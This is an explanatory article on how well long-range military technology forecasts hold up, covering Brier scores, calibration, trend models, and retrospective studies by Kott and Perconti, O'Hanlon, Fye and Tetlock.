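# Forecasting technology threats beyond a few years, and why machine intelligence is hard to predict

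## What a technology threat forecast is and how it is judged

Technology threat forecasting means trying to predict which technical capabilities an opponent could use to defeat a defence, and when. The opponent may be a state, a small group or, in recent writing, an AI system outside human control. Modern technology forecasting arguably began in 1945, according to *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of the field by the US National Research Council. That year, a committee led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons*, a study of wartime technology and its consequences, for the US Army Air Forces.

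Armed forces want such forecasts because weapons take a long time to build and then stay in use for decades. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022) dates the order to begin concept work on the US Navy's Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, to July 2008. The Navy plans to have the first boat ready for operations in October 2030 and expects the class to serve through 2084, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Anyone who worked on the concept in 2008 therefore needed some view of undersea warfare 76 years ahead. The programme's official goals include "remaining survivable through 2080". That goal rests on a defence assumption, which is something a plan takes as given about what opponents can do. Here, the assumption is that submarines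 will stay hard to find.

Columbia is a large and slow programme, and two decades from concept to first operation is longer than GAO's averages for major Pentagon programmes. The 43 that have reached first operation took an average of 11 years (132 months), and another 17 that have not are scheduled to take an average of 149 months. But GAO counts from a programme's formal start, which can come long after the concept work. Columbia formally began in January 2017, according to the Department, eight and a half years after it ordered the concept phase. GAO also expects the average to rise, because many programmes have delayed interim milestones without moving the final date.

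Service life then adds decades. The Pentagon plans to keep buying F-35 fighters until the mid-2040s, and GAO gives 2088 as the end of the programme's life. The Navy does not expect to start buying its next attack submarine before 2040. The Pentagon also sets a weapon's requirements years before anyone builds it, and GAO warns that some costly systems therefore risk being obsolete on delivery. The requirements for Columbia do reserve 3% of the boat's weight, 10% of its cooling capacity and 10% of its electrical power for future growth. Those margins allow for new equipment that fits within them, but they would not help much if an opponent found a way to track the boat.

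A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. Up to five years is short, six to ten is medium, and eleven or more is long. Most of a major weapon's working life comes eleven or more years after its design begins, so it falls at a long horizon. Even the Pentagon's fast track for prototypes and early fielding, the "middle tier of acquisition", has a target of five years, the full length of a short horizon.

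### Four different claims

The National Research Council's definition of a technology forecast takes in invention, timing, performance and the rate at which a technology spreads. For threats it helps to separate four claims:

- A technique is possible.
- A working system exists.
- Many people or forces use it.
- It changes the balance between attack and defence.

A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the next. A possible technique is often far from a working system. Engineers measure that distance with the technology readiness level, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in use). GAO generally treats a technology as mature at level 7. Of 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast track between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with technologies below level 7, some at level 3 or 4.

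A forecaster in 2012 could have been right that a new ground-control system for the GPS satellites was feasible and badly wrong about when it would be in service. Nobody doubted that software could control navigation satellites, since older software already did. But in late 2025, after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling the new system.

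Adoption is a separate matter. The National Research Council found that early forecasts of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet missed the market because forecasters did not foresee how falling prices would combine with network effects (each new user makes the product more valuable to the others). Xerox had a working graphical interface and mouse in its Star computer, but its managers did not see what these would do to the company's own business. In defence, adoption determines how many opponents a planner faces. Only one or two rival states can threaten a country with a technique that costs billions, but any small group could acquire it if the price fell to that of a laptop.

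Planners care most about the balance between attack and defence, but it is also the hardest thing to forecast because it depends on how the other side responds. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of the U-boat, which was lethal in its time but is not so today. A forecaster in 1940 could have correctly predicted more and better U-boats and still wrongly expected Germany to win in the Atlantic. If a defender believes a warning and builds a counter in time, the threat never materialises, and the successful warning looks like a false alarm.

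It is fairly easy to check whether a civilian product went on sale by a given year, but harder to check whether a rival has a secret weapon because, as Generous and colleagues note, countries try to hide breakthroughs that give them an advantage. Whether a weapon has changed the balance may stay in dispute until there is a war. A good success rate on the easy questions is therefore only weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are on the hard ones.

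### How forecasters work

The oldest method is expert judgement, which means asking one specialist or a panel what will happen. A single expert's forecast is subject to that person's biases, and in an open panel a forceful member can sway the others.

RAND, a research corporation set up to help the US Air Force, devised the Delphi method to combine expert judgements into a forecast. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, the organisers send back a summary, and the experts may then revise their answers. This repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete, and the median answer serves as the group's forecast. In a 1964 study, RAND asked participants to name scientific breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Critics object that the push for consensus can suppress the dissenting view a planner most needs to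 hear.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. Moore's law, the long, regular improvement in computer chips, is the usual example. The method works as long as the forces behind the trend stay roughly the same.

Scenarios are stories about alternative futures, meant to make planners consider events they would otherwise dismiss. Herman Kahn used them at RAND to think through nuclear deterrence. A scenario usually has no probability attached, so nobody can score it for accuracy afterwards.

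In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask many people the same questions about what will happen by a set date. Participants give probabilities for the answers and can revise those probabilities as news comes in. Once the answers are known, the organisers score everyone by the same rule. In a prediction market, people instead trade on an outcome, and observers treat the price as its probability.

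The National Research Council advises forecasters to use several methods on the same problem.

### Scoring a probability

If an analyst writes that there is "a serious chance" of a rival fielding a new submarine-hunting sensor "in the coming years", no later event could show the forecast to be wrong. To make it checkable, the analyst has to name a date, say what would count as fielding the sensor, and give a numerical probability. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who thought that leaving out the uncertainty generally does the greatest possible damage to a forecast's quality and value.

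Weather forecasters were also the people who worked out how to mark such numbers. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had argued about verification for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now bears his name is simple. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version added up the squares for every possible outcome, so older papers may give figures exactly twice as large.)

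| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If two analysts forecast the sensor by 2030, one at 90% and the other at 60%, and it does not appear, the confident analyst scores 0.81 and the cautious one gets a better, lower score of 0.36. The confident analyst can still do better over many questions. If that analyst makes ten forecasts at 90% and nine come true, the average score is 0.09. If the cautious analyst makes ten at 60% and six come true, the average is 0.24. Both analysts' probabilities matched how often the events happened, but the confident analyst knew enough to predict them with more certainty.

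Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and states it expects a score of 0.21, while stating 100% raises that to 0.30. If the rule used the absolute difference between p and the outcome instead of its square, the same person would do best by stating 100%.

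### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. About 70% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance should have happened. Good calibration is necessary, but it isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If 20 of 100 candidate technologies will arrive within ten years, a forecaster who gives each one a 20% chance has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16, but has told the planner nothing about which ones to worry about. Another forecaster gives 80% to a group of 20, of which 16 arrive, and 5% to the remaining 80, of which 4 arrive. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has separated the likely technologies from the unlikely ones, which lowers the Brier score to 0.07.

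A Brier score of 0.07 means little by itself, because some questions are easier than others. It has to be compared with the score of a simple baseline, a rule that takes no expertise to apply. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of teaching slides from Environment Canada, distinguishes accuracy, which the Brier score measures, from skill, which the Brier skill score measures. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. If the baseline is "20% for everything", the forecaster in the example has a skill score of 1 − 0.07/0.16, or about 0.56. A skill score of zero means that the forecaster was only as accurate as the baseline.

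The usual baselines for technology forecasts are "no change" and "the trend continues". "No change" is hard to beat when the events are rare. If only 5 of 100 feared weapons appear, a forecaster who gives all of them a probability of zero scores 0.05, which looks excellent even though the forecaster missed all 5 that appeared.

"The trend continues" is a better rule for anything that people measure regularly, though it can fail suddenly. Generous and colleagues give the example of predicting a protein's shape, which matters for defence against biological weapons. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best methods on the most complex proteins in a regular competition rose from about 14% to 32%, less than one percentage point a year. They calculate that at that pace, researchers would have reached near-experimental accuracy in the 2070s. DeepMind's AlphaFold system reached it in 2020,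 so a forecast based on the trend in 2016 would have been wrong within four years.

How surprising such a jump looks depends a good deal on the baseline. In the same paper, Generous and colleagues discuss an AI weather model reported to run 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. That speed-up is between 15 and 16 doublings, which would take about 23 years if computers doubled in speed every 18 months, and this is how they arrive at 2045. But their baseline counts only faster hardware. Programmers also find better methods without AI, and including those would have given an earlier date. They also chose their cases because AI had jumped ahead in them, so the examples show that trends can break within a few years, but not how often this happens.

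Long forecasts are also difficult to score because there are few of them and the results come in late. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 70% will still see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time, so ten results are too few to distinguish good calibration from mediocre. A weather forecaster collects ten results in ten days, but someone who makes twenty-year forecasts has to wait twenty years for the first batch, and by then the method, the experts and perhaps the whole field have changed.

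Forecasts can also fail by omission, when a technology arrives that no forecast named. Brier scores don't measure these failures because they cover only the questions forecasters were asked. An analyst could score very well on every question she was asked and still miss the one weapon that beat the defence.

A forecast's score also doesn't settle what to do. The Brier formula penalizes a missed threat and a false alarm equally. Giving 10% to something that happens scores 0.81, and so does giving 90% to something that does not. For a planner, one error can be far more harmful than the other. A year of unneeded research on submarine detection does much less harm than having a fleet that an enemy can find. The National Research Council accordingly counts a forecast as successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This standard is sensible but hard to apply,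 because nobody can observe the decisions people would otherwise have made.

Researchers disagree about whether forecasts stay accurate beyond a few years. Some say forecasts made twenty years ahead have been good enough to plan with, while others say experts lose most of their advantage over a simple baseline well before then. They also disagree about whether AI is a special case. It might be one because its abilities are unusually hard to predict, or because it disrupts the trends people use to forecast everything else, as it did with protein structures.

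## The case that twenty-year technology forecasts are accurate enough to use

Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, reports that when researchers check forecasts of military technology up to 30 years ahead, they find about 70 to 80% were right. He argues that famous mistakes give the wrong impression of this record. In one of the mistakes he cites, Vannevar Bush, who helped shape American government science, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years.

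Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory when he wrote this. He claims that forecasts are good enough to guide research spending and to stop an army from starting programmes decades too early, not that they can be exact. His example is Future Combat Systems, a very ambitious Army modernisation programme that failed. He thinks the Army should have been able to predict in the 1990s that the necessary technology was still decades away.

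### Forecasts from the 1990s about 2020

The figure comes mostly from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Philip Perconti was the laboratory's director. The two men searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described military technology in 2020, and kept five sources:

- a magazine article by Newman
- a think-tank report by Vickers
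- a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution
- papers by Scales and a co-author on an Army study project
- a war novel by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer

They took 81 statements from these sources. They left out anything too vague to check, anything about nuclear, chemical or biological warfare, and anything that concerned only ships or aircraft, because their expertise was in ground warfare.

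A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system of the kind described that was on sale, in use (even experimentally), or at technology readiness level 8, which means that engineers had built it and qualified it in tests. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because whether an army buys and uses a weapon depends on politics and wars as well as technology. Their study therefore tests whether forecasters can predict that a working system will exist, but not whether they can predict how many forces will have it or how it will affect the balance between attack and defence.

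Ten senior civilian Army scientists graded the statements independently, each only in fields they knew. Grades ran from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit possible. The scientists gave 637 grades in all, at least four per statement. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view instead of an average, and gave extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

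The mean accuracy was 0.76. Since 71 of the 81 statements ended up with either 0 or 1, that is close to saying that three-quarters of them came true. The results varied a good deal by category:

| Category | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
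| Protection | 0.67 |
| Platforms (vehicles and aircraft) | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 statements in the three information categories averaged 0.87, and the 43 in the four physical categories averaged 0.65. A gap this large would be unlikely if the groups did not really differ. The significance level was 0.004 when half-true statements counted as hits and 0.035 when they counted as misses.

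Kott and Perconti print all 81 statements but give the individual grades for only three. Seven of nine assessors gave full marks to the forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would work as a scout. Six of seven gave half marks to the forecast of a tilt-rotor "combat air platform", and the other gave zero, even though the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor transport, had been in service for about a decade. Presumably they didn't count a transport as a "combat" platform.

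Some of the other forecasts are fairly easy to check. O'Hanlon expected guided mortar rounds and wide use of mine-resistant vehicles, and both arrived. Peters's 1991 novel described a tank with an unmanned gun mount and a crew of three in the front of the hull, which is the layout of the Russian T-14 that appeared in 2015. But by 2020 no army had the predicted electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, or the predicted combat vehicle that skimmed over the terrain without touching it. O'Hanlon was too cautious in one forecast. He thought networks would not have the capacity to distribute imagery on the battlefield, but troops were watching live drone video long before 2020.

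### How much the 76% is worth

Many of the statements were not hard to get right. "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" and the "no change" forecast that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s each count for as much in the average as Peters's tank. Kott and Perconti did not compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, so 0.76 measures how accurate they were but not whether they did better than such a baseline would have.

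The list also includes forecasts that contradict each other. Peters predicted a gunship with an electromagnetic gun, while O'Hanlon predicted there would be no such guns on ground or air platforms. A planner who read both in 2000 would have had to choose between them, and the average accuracy across all the authors doesn't show how well that planner would have chosen.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge several other limits. They turned hedged forecasts into flat ones, so "X may be available if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available by 2020". A cautious forecaster could therefore score zero for something he had only called possible, or get credit for a certainty he never had. The change also makes it impossible to check calibration, because no probabilities are left. The assessors had to guess what brief, vague statements had meant 20 or more years earlier, and they could use only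 public information. The assessors also worked for the Army, whose laboratory was making the case for forecasting, although Kott and Perconti do not list that as a problem.

Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that the forecasters missed, which they consider the most serious limit of their study. They call such an omission "just as serious" as a false prediction, since a country that fails to foresee a critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. The 76% is evidence that a technology on the forecasters' list had a good chance of existing by 2020, but it does not measure what share of the technologies that existed by 2020 were on the list.

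They also report two more generous measures: 66 statements (81%) were at least half true, and 72 (89%) pointed to a direction in which research had advanced and was still active. The second measure is reasonable for a research manager, who mainly wants to avoid dead ends. It is of little use to someone who has to know what an opponent will have in service, because a weapon can remain a promising research direction for decades.

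Other long-range studies gave similar results, according to Kott and Perconti. In 1981, a Delphi panel on mental health care judged which of 18 scenarios would happen within 30 years. Parente and Anderson-Parente found in 2011 that 13 of the 18 judgements (72%) had been right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but rests on very few cases. Halal's TechCast project asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries, and its forecasts for ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. Fye and colleagues found a much lower success rate, 14% at horizons of 11 years or more, but they counted a forecast as successful only if its date was about right.

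Kott and Perconti (2025) have since made their case in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, written for the NATO Defense College. They put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition, and recommend that NATO use long-term forecasts to guide its research and development.

### O'Hanlon's review of his own forecasts

O'Hanlon's book was the largest source for the Army study, contributing 33 statements, some of which other authors had also made. His record and the study's 76% figure are therefore not independent evidence. But he has also published his own review, which covers ships, aircraft and submarines as well as ground warfare.

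O'Hanlon wrote *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000) to argue against the popular 1990s idea that a "revolution in military affairs" was under way. Its advocates pointed to how fast computers were improving and claimed that vehicles, rockets and other technologies were starting to improve at a similar pace. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) explains that he tested this claim by dividing military technology into 29 fields and estimating how far each would advance by 2020.

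O'Hanlon began with the limits that physics sets on engineering. He then read the research literature, made a first estimate for each field and took it to specialists, including some at the nuclear and other weapons laboratories. A twenty-year horizon suited this method because weapons take so long to develop. The F-35 fighter, the Virginia-class submarine and the Ford-class aircraft carrier were all in research or further along in 2000, so anyone who looked at work in progress could foresee much of the 2020 force. O'Hanlon admits that "prediction" is almost too grand a word for this in the case of large platforms.

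Physics mattered most in the forecast for submarines. O'Hanlon rejected the claim, made by some enthusiasts in the 1990s, that new sensors would make the oceans "transparent". He reasoned that light and almost all other electromagnetic radiation fade out within 100 to 200 metres of water, and that sonar was already a mature technology. By 2018, he reported, submarines were probably becoming quieter faster than sonar was becoming more sensitive. His 18-year forecast that submarines would stay hard to detect, which the Columbia class depends on, therefore held up for a reason he had stated in advance.

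He rated each field by how fast he expected it to change. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously could not even attempt. In 2018 he went back and graded himself:

| Rating in 2000 | Number of fields | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 (computer hardware and software) | Both ratings stand |
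| High | 8 | None stands: 7 fell to moderate, and robotics rose to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 stand; radar and missiles rose to high |

Nineteen of O'Hanlon's 29 ratings held up, and he considers his cautious view generally borne out. Someone who had rated every field "moderate" in 2000 would have matched 24 of his 29 later verdicts, but would have missed all three revolutions, which are what a planner most needs to know about. O'Hanlon predicted two of them. His method was good at identifying fields that were about to transform and fields that physics or maturity would hold back, but it failed for the group in between, where he got all eight wrong.

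O'Hanlon traces the robotics error to looking at technologies one at a time. Small, cheap computers went into every kind of machine, and the wars after 2001 gave the US military urgent reasons to use them. His other major error was failing to foresee how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them, although he expected computers to improve enormously. He says this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period, yet none of his 29 fields covered it. When he repeated the exercise in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (O'Hanlon, 2020), he kept all 29 fields and added ten, including offensive cyber capabilities and artificial intelligence. He concludes that scientists' inventions are partly foreseeable over 20 years, but that it is much harder to foresee how armed forces will combine them or what weaknesses they will build into their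 own systems.

### The 1967 list and the role of steady trends

An older set of forecasts shows the same gap between information technology and other fields. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge the accuracy of these forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate.

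About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included business use of computers, cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive ground-based missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field.

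Albright thinks this is because the trends in computing and communications were already visible in 1967. Capability was rising and costs were falling steadily, and each fall in cost let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for trends of this kind. He drew this lesson after seeing the results, so the 1967 list can't be used to test it. The 1990s forecasts are a better test because different people made them a generation later, and the forecasts about information technologies were again much more accurate than the others. Kott and Perconti are more cautious about the cause, calling the reasons for the gap "far from obvious" and suggesting that it may depend on how mature each technology was.

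Kahn and Wiener did not know which of their forecasts to trust. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that the innovations on their list were very likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he notes that their wording leaves some room for doubt. A planner in 1967 who believed the whole list would have been wrong more often than right, but would have done well by believing only the forecasts backed by steady trends.

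### Why a trend can carry a forecast

Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. O'Hanlon gives roughly 10 million transistors per chip for 2000 and more than 1 billion for 2015, a rise of about a hundredfold. A forecaster in 2000 using only the two-year doubling would have predicted about 1.8 billion for 2015.

Wright's law, from 1936, ties cost to experience instead of time. Unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that total grows by the same percentage every year, Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast, because cost then also falls by a fixed percentage every year. In practice the two laws are hard to tell apart. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues in which Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was close behind. *How well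 do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast is too high or too low, the other's usually is too, by a similar amount.

Planners also need to know how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work this out by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

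log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the long-run trend, such as a 10% fall in cost each year, and the shock is whatever else changes the cost that year. An analyst who fits a straight line through past data usually assumes that the cost will return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, a bad year moves the starting point for every later year, so the shocks accumulate.

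In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the forecast error in log cost is roughly

K² × (t + t²/m)

where K is the size of the typical yearly shock, t is the horizon in years and m is the number of years of data behind the forecast. The first term, t, comes from the accumulating shocks. The second, t²/m, comes from not knowing the true drift: if the estimate is off by one percentage point a year, the forecast is off by about 20 points after 20 years. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the data record.

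Solar panels have a K of about 0.15. With 20 years of data and a horizon of 3 years, the variance is 0.15² × (3 + 9/20), or about 0.078. The square root is 0.28, and undoing the logarithm gives an error factor of 1.3. About two times in three, the real cost should lie between the forecast divided by 1.3 and the forecast multiplied by 1.3. For a horizon of 20 years, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.6.

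These factors are somewhat too low. When Farmer and Lafond compared the simple formula with real data, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, because shocks tend to push in the same direction for more than one year. Their corrected model allows for this:

| Horizon | Error factor, simple formula | Error factor, with correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 2.2 |
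| 20 years | 2.6 | 3.6 |

An error of a factor of 3.6 is easier to tolerate when the trend itself moves further in the same time. If the cost of solar panels fell 10% a year, it would drop to about a seventh of its starting level in 20 years. Even if the actual cost were 3.6 times the forecast, it would be only about half the starting cost. Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

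The same calculation suggests why computing has been much easier to forecast. By the paper's estimates, 20 years of the trend in transistor costs would make a transistor about 22,000 times cheaper, with an error factor of about 8. Despite that large error, a planner can be sure that computing will be thousands of times cheaper. Aluminium's price trend is a fall of about a third over 20 years, with an error factor of 2, so a forecaster can't even be confident that the price will go down.

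Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from past dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies, at horizons of up to 20 years, using only six years of data each time. The errors grew with the horizon much as the corrected model predicted. The test included sudden breaks in trend, but they were not common or large enough to make the forecasts useless. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the data series were long enough to test this well.

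The choice of technologies probably makes the results look better than a planner could expect. The original set had 66 technologies, of which 13 were dropped because they showed no significant improvement over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Most of the remaining 53 are industrial chemicals, and none is a weapon. The model also forecasts only the cost of existing technologies, so it can estimate when a known sensor might become cheap enough for a small group to buy, but it can't predict a new kind of sensor.

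Kott argues that weapons follow long trends as well. He compared weapons from longbows to tanks by the kinetic energy they can direct at a target per unit of time and weight. This measure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. A single technology usually improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and another replaces it, as rifles replaced muskets. On this view, the trend depends on a steady supply of disruptive inventions, so their arrival doesn't undermine the forecast.

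It is harder to say how much these weapon trends support the case. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, find a smooth trend in infantry weapons over 800 years, but they do so by searching for a combination of range, rate of fire, projectile mass and velocity that produces one. No obvious single measure, such as projectile energy, rises regularly over the period. A curve chosen because it fits past data still needs to be tested on later data. The longer trend also broke once. A forecaster in the 1830s who relied on the previous five centuries would have expected this measure of firepower to rise by about 40% in the next 30 years, but at the new rate it quadrupled.

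## The case that accuracy falls away after a few years

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared old forecasts with what later happened. It found that forecasts of when a technology would arrive were right about 38 to 39% of the time at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% of the time at eleven years or more. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year, so a five-year forecast could be off by a year and a half and a 20-year forecast by six years. Long forecasts failed more often even though they had more room for error.

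The success rate was almost the same at short and medium horizons, so the study is a reason to doubt forecasts beyond ten years, but not to treat a nine-year forecast as much worse than a four-year one.

Fye and colleagues looked at nine attributes of each forecast, and only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and were the best at predicting when something would happen. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point, but often at the wrong time. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, so a planner can't correct the errors by adding a few years to every date.

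Mullins, one of the co-authors, led a larger study for the Pentagon in 2012. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found 2,092 specific enough to assess. They checked 1,055 against later evidence, compared with 310 in the earlier project. Again, short-term forecasts did better than medium- and long-term ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. But the team could not build a model that used the recorded attributes to predict which forecasts would succeed, so a forecast's method and horizon are only a rough guide to whether it will be right.

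### Two ways to count a success

The 14% that Fye and colleagues found is far below the 76% accuracy that Kott and Perconti found for military forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead, but much of the difference could come from how the two studies counted successes. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, while Fye and colleagues asked whether it arrived close to the forecast date.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if the technology arrived within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 has a horizon of 24 years, and 30% of that is 7.2 years, so the technology would have to arrive between late 2012 and early 2027.

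| Technology arrives in | "Exists by 2020" | "Within 30% of the horizon" |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Success | Failure |
| 2015 | Success | Success |
| 2026 | Failure | Success |
| 2035 | Failure | Failure |

The same list of forecasts can score very differently under the two rules. Suppose someone in 1996 named 100 technologies for 2020. Sixty arrived by 2010, 15 arrived between 2013 and 2020, 10 arrived between 2021 and 2026, and 15 came later or never. The list would score 75% under the first rule, which counts everything that arrived by 2020, and 25% under the second, which counts only what arrived close to 2020. Real forecasts may not follow this pattern, but easy ones often do. The prediction that computers would be widely used on the battlefield was bound to succeed under the first rule but could fail under the second by coming true too early.

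Which rule is better depends on the decision. A planner choosing what a vehicle must withstand in 2020 needs to know which threats will exist by then, including any that arrived in 2010. A planner deciding when to start work on a countermeasure needs to know when the threat will arrive. If it arrives ten years earlier than forecast, the forecast still counts as a success under the first rule, even though the force has spent a decade without protection.

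The studies also used different forecasts. Kott and Perconti took theirs from five sources by people who had thought hard about future warfare, while Mullins's team went through hundreds of documents from universities, companies, governments and elsewhere. Both projects left out statements too vague to check. For these reasons, neither figure describes technology forecasts in general.

Both studies also lacked a convincing baseline. Mullins's team compared forecasts with a theoretical random guess, and six of eight methods did better. But it is unclear what a random guess would be for a question such as "When will robots carry supplies to the front line?", because a question about a date has no natural set of answers to guess from. Guessing whether a president will still be in office, by contrast, gives a 50% chance of being right because there are only two possible answers.

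The fall from 38% to 14% is stronger evidence than the 14% alone, because Fye and colleagues applied the same rule at every horizon. But some of the fall may come from the choice of subjects. People tend to make two-year forecasts about products that are nearly ready and 20-year forecasts about technologies that nobody yet knows how to build. The arrival of those technologies would be harder to date even if a longer horizon did not itself reduce accuracy.

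### Why old forecasts settle so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, looked for better evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He considered the studies by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, among others, and paid for a 2018 follow-up by Mullins that focused on long horizons. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

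Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 stated that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast predicted 400 cities of more than a million people in 2000, but neither of the follow-up study's two sources gave a figure for that year, and people disagree about what counts as a city.

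Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so Muehlhauser could seldom check their calibration. He also found that most of the old exercises had no plan to check the forecasts later, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard to be accurate.

None of this shows that long-range forecasting fails. Forecasts too vague to score have not been shown to be wrong, and the people who made vague statements in 1964 might have done well if they had been made to give a number and a date. Muehlhauser is agnostic, and the foundation kept making long-range forecasts with probabilities attached so that it could score them later. Prieto (2022) offers a little evidence against a decline in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, which reports that longer horizons did not hurt the accuracy of the foundation's own forecasts, although these came from its work on grants and had nothing to do with weapons.

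Not knowing whether long forecasts are accurate still weakens the case for relying on them. A navy that builds a submarine to last until 2084 needs a reason to believe the forecast behind it, not just a lack of proof that such forecasts fail.

### What experts could see 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* found that experts' accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead. People often cite him for the claim that it falls towards chance about five years out. The fall was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected from how people talk about it, and only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock wrote.

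The rest of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored two sets of them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 forecasters specialised in borders and secession. The others were well-educated generalists.

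Three countries on the lists later declared themselves nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. "Average rate" means giving every case a probability equal to how often such events happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | No change | Average rate | Generalists | Specialists |
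|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
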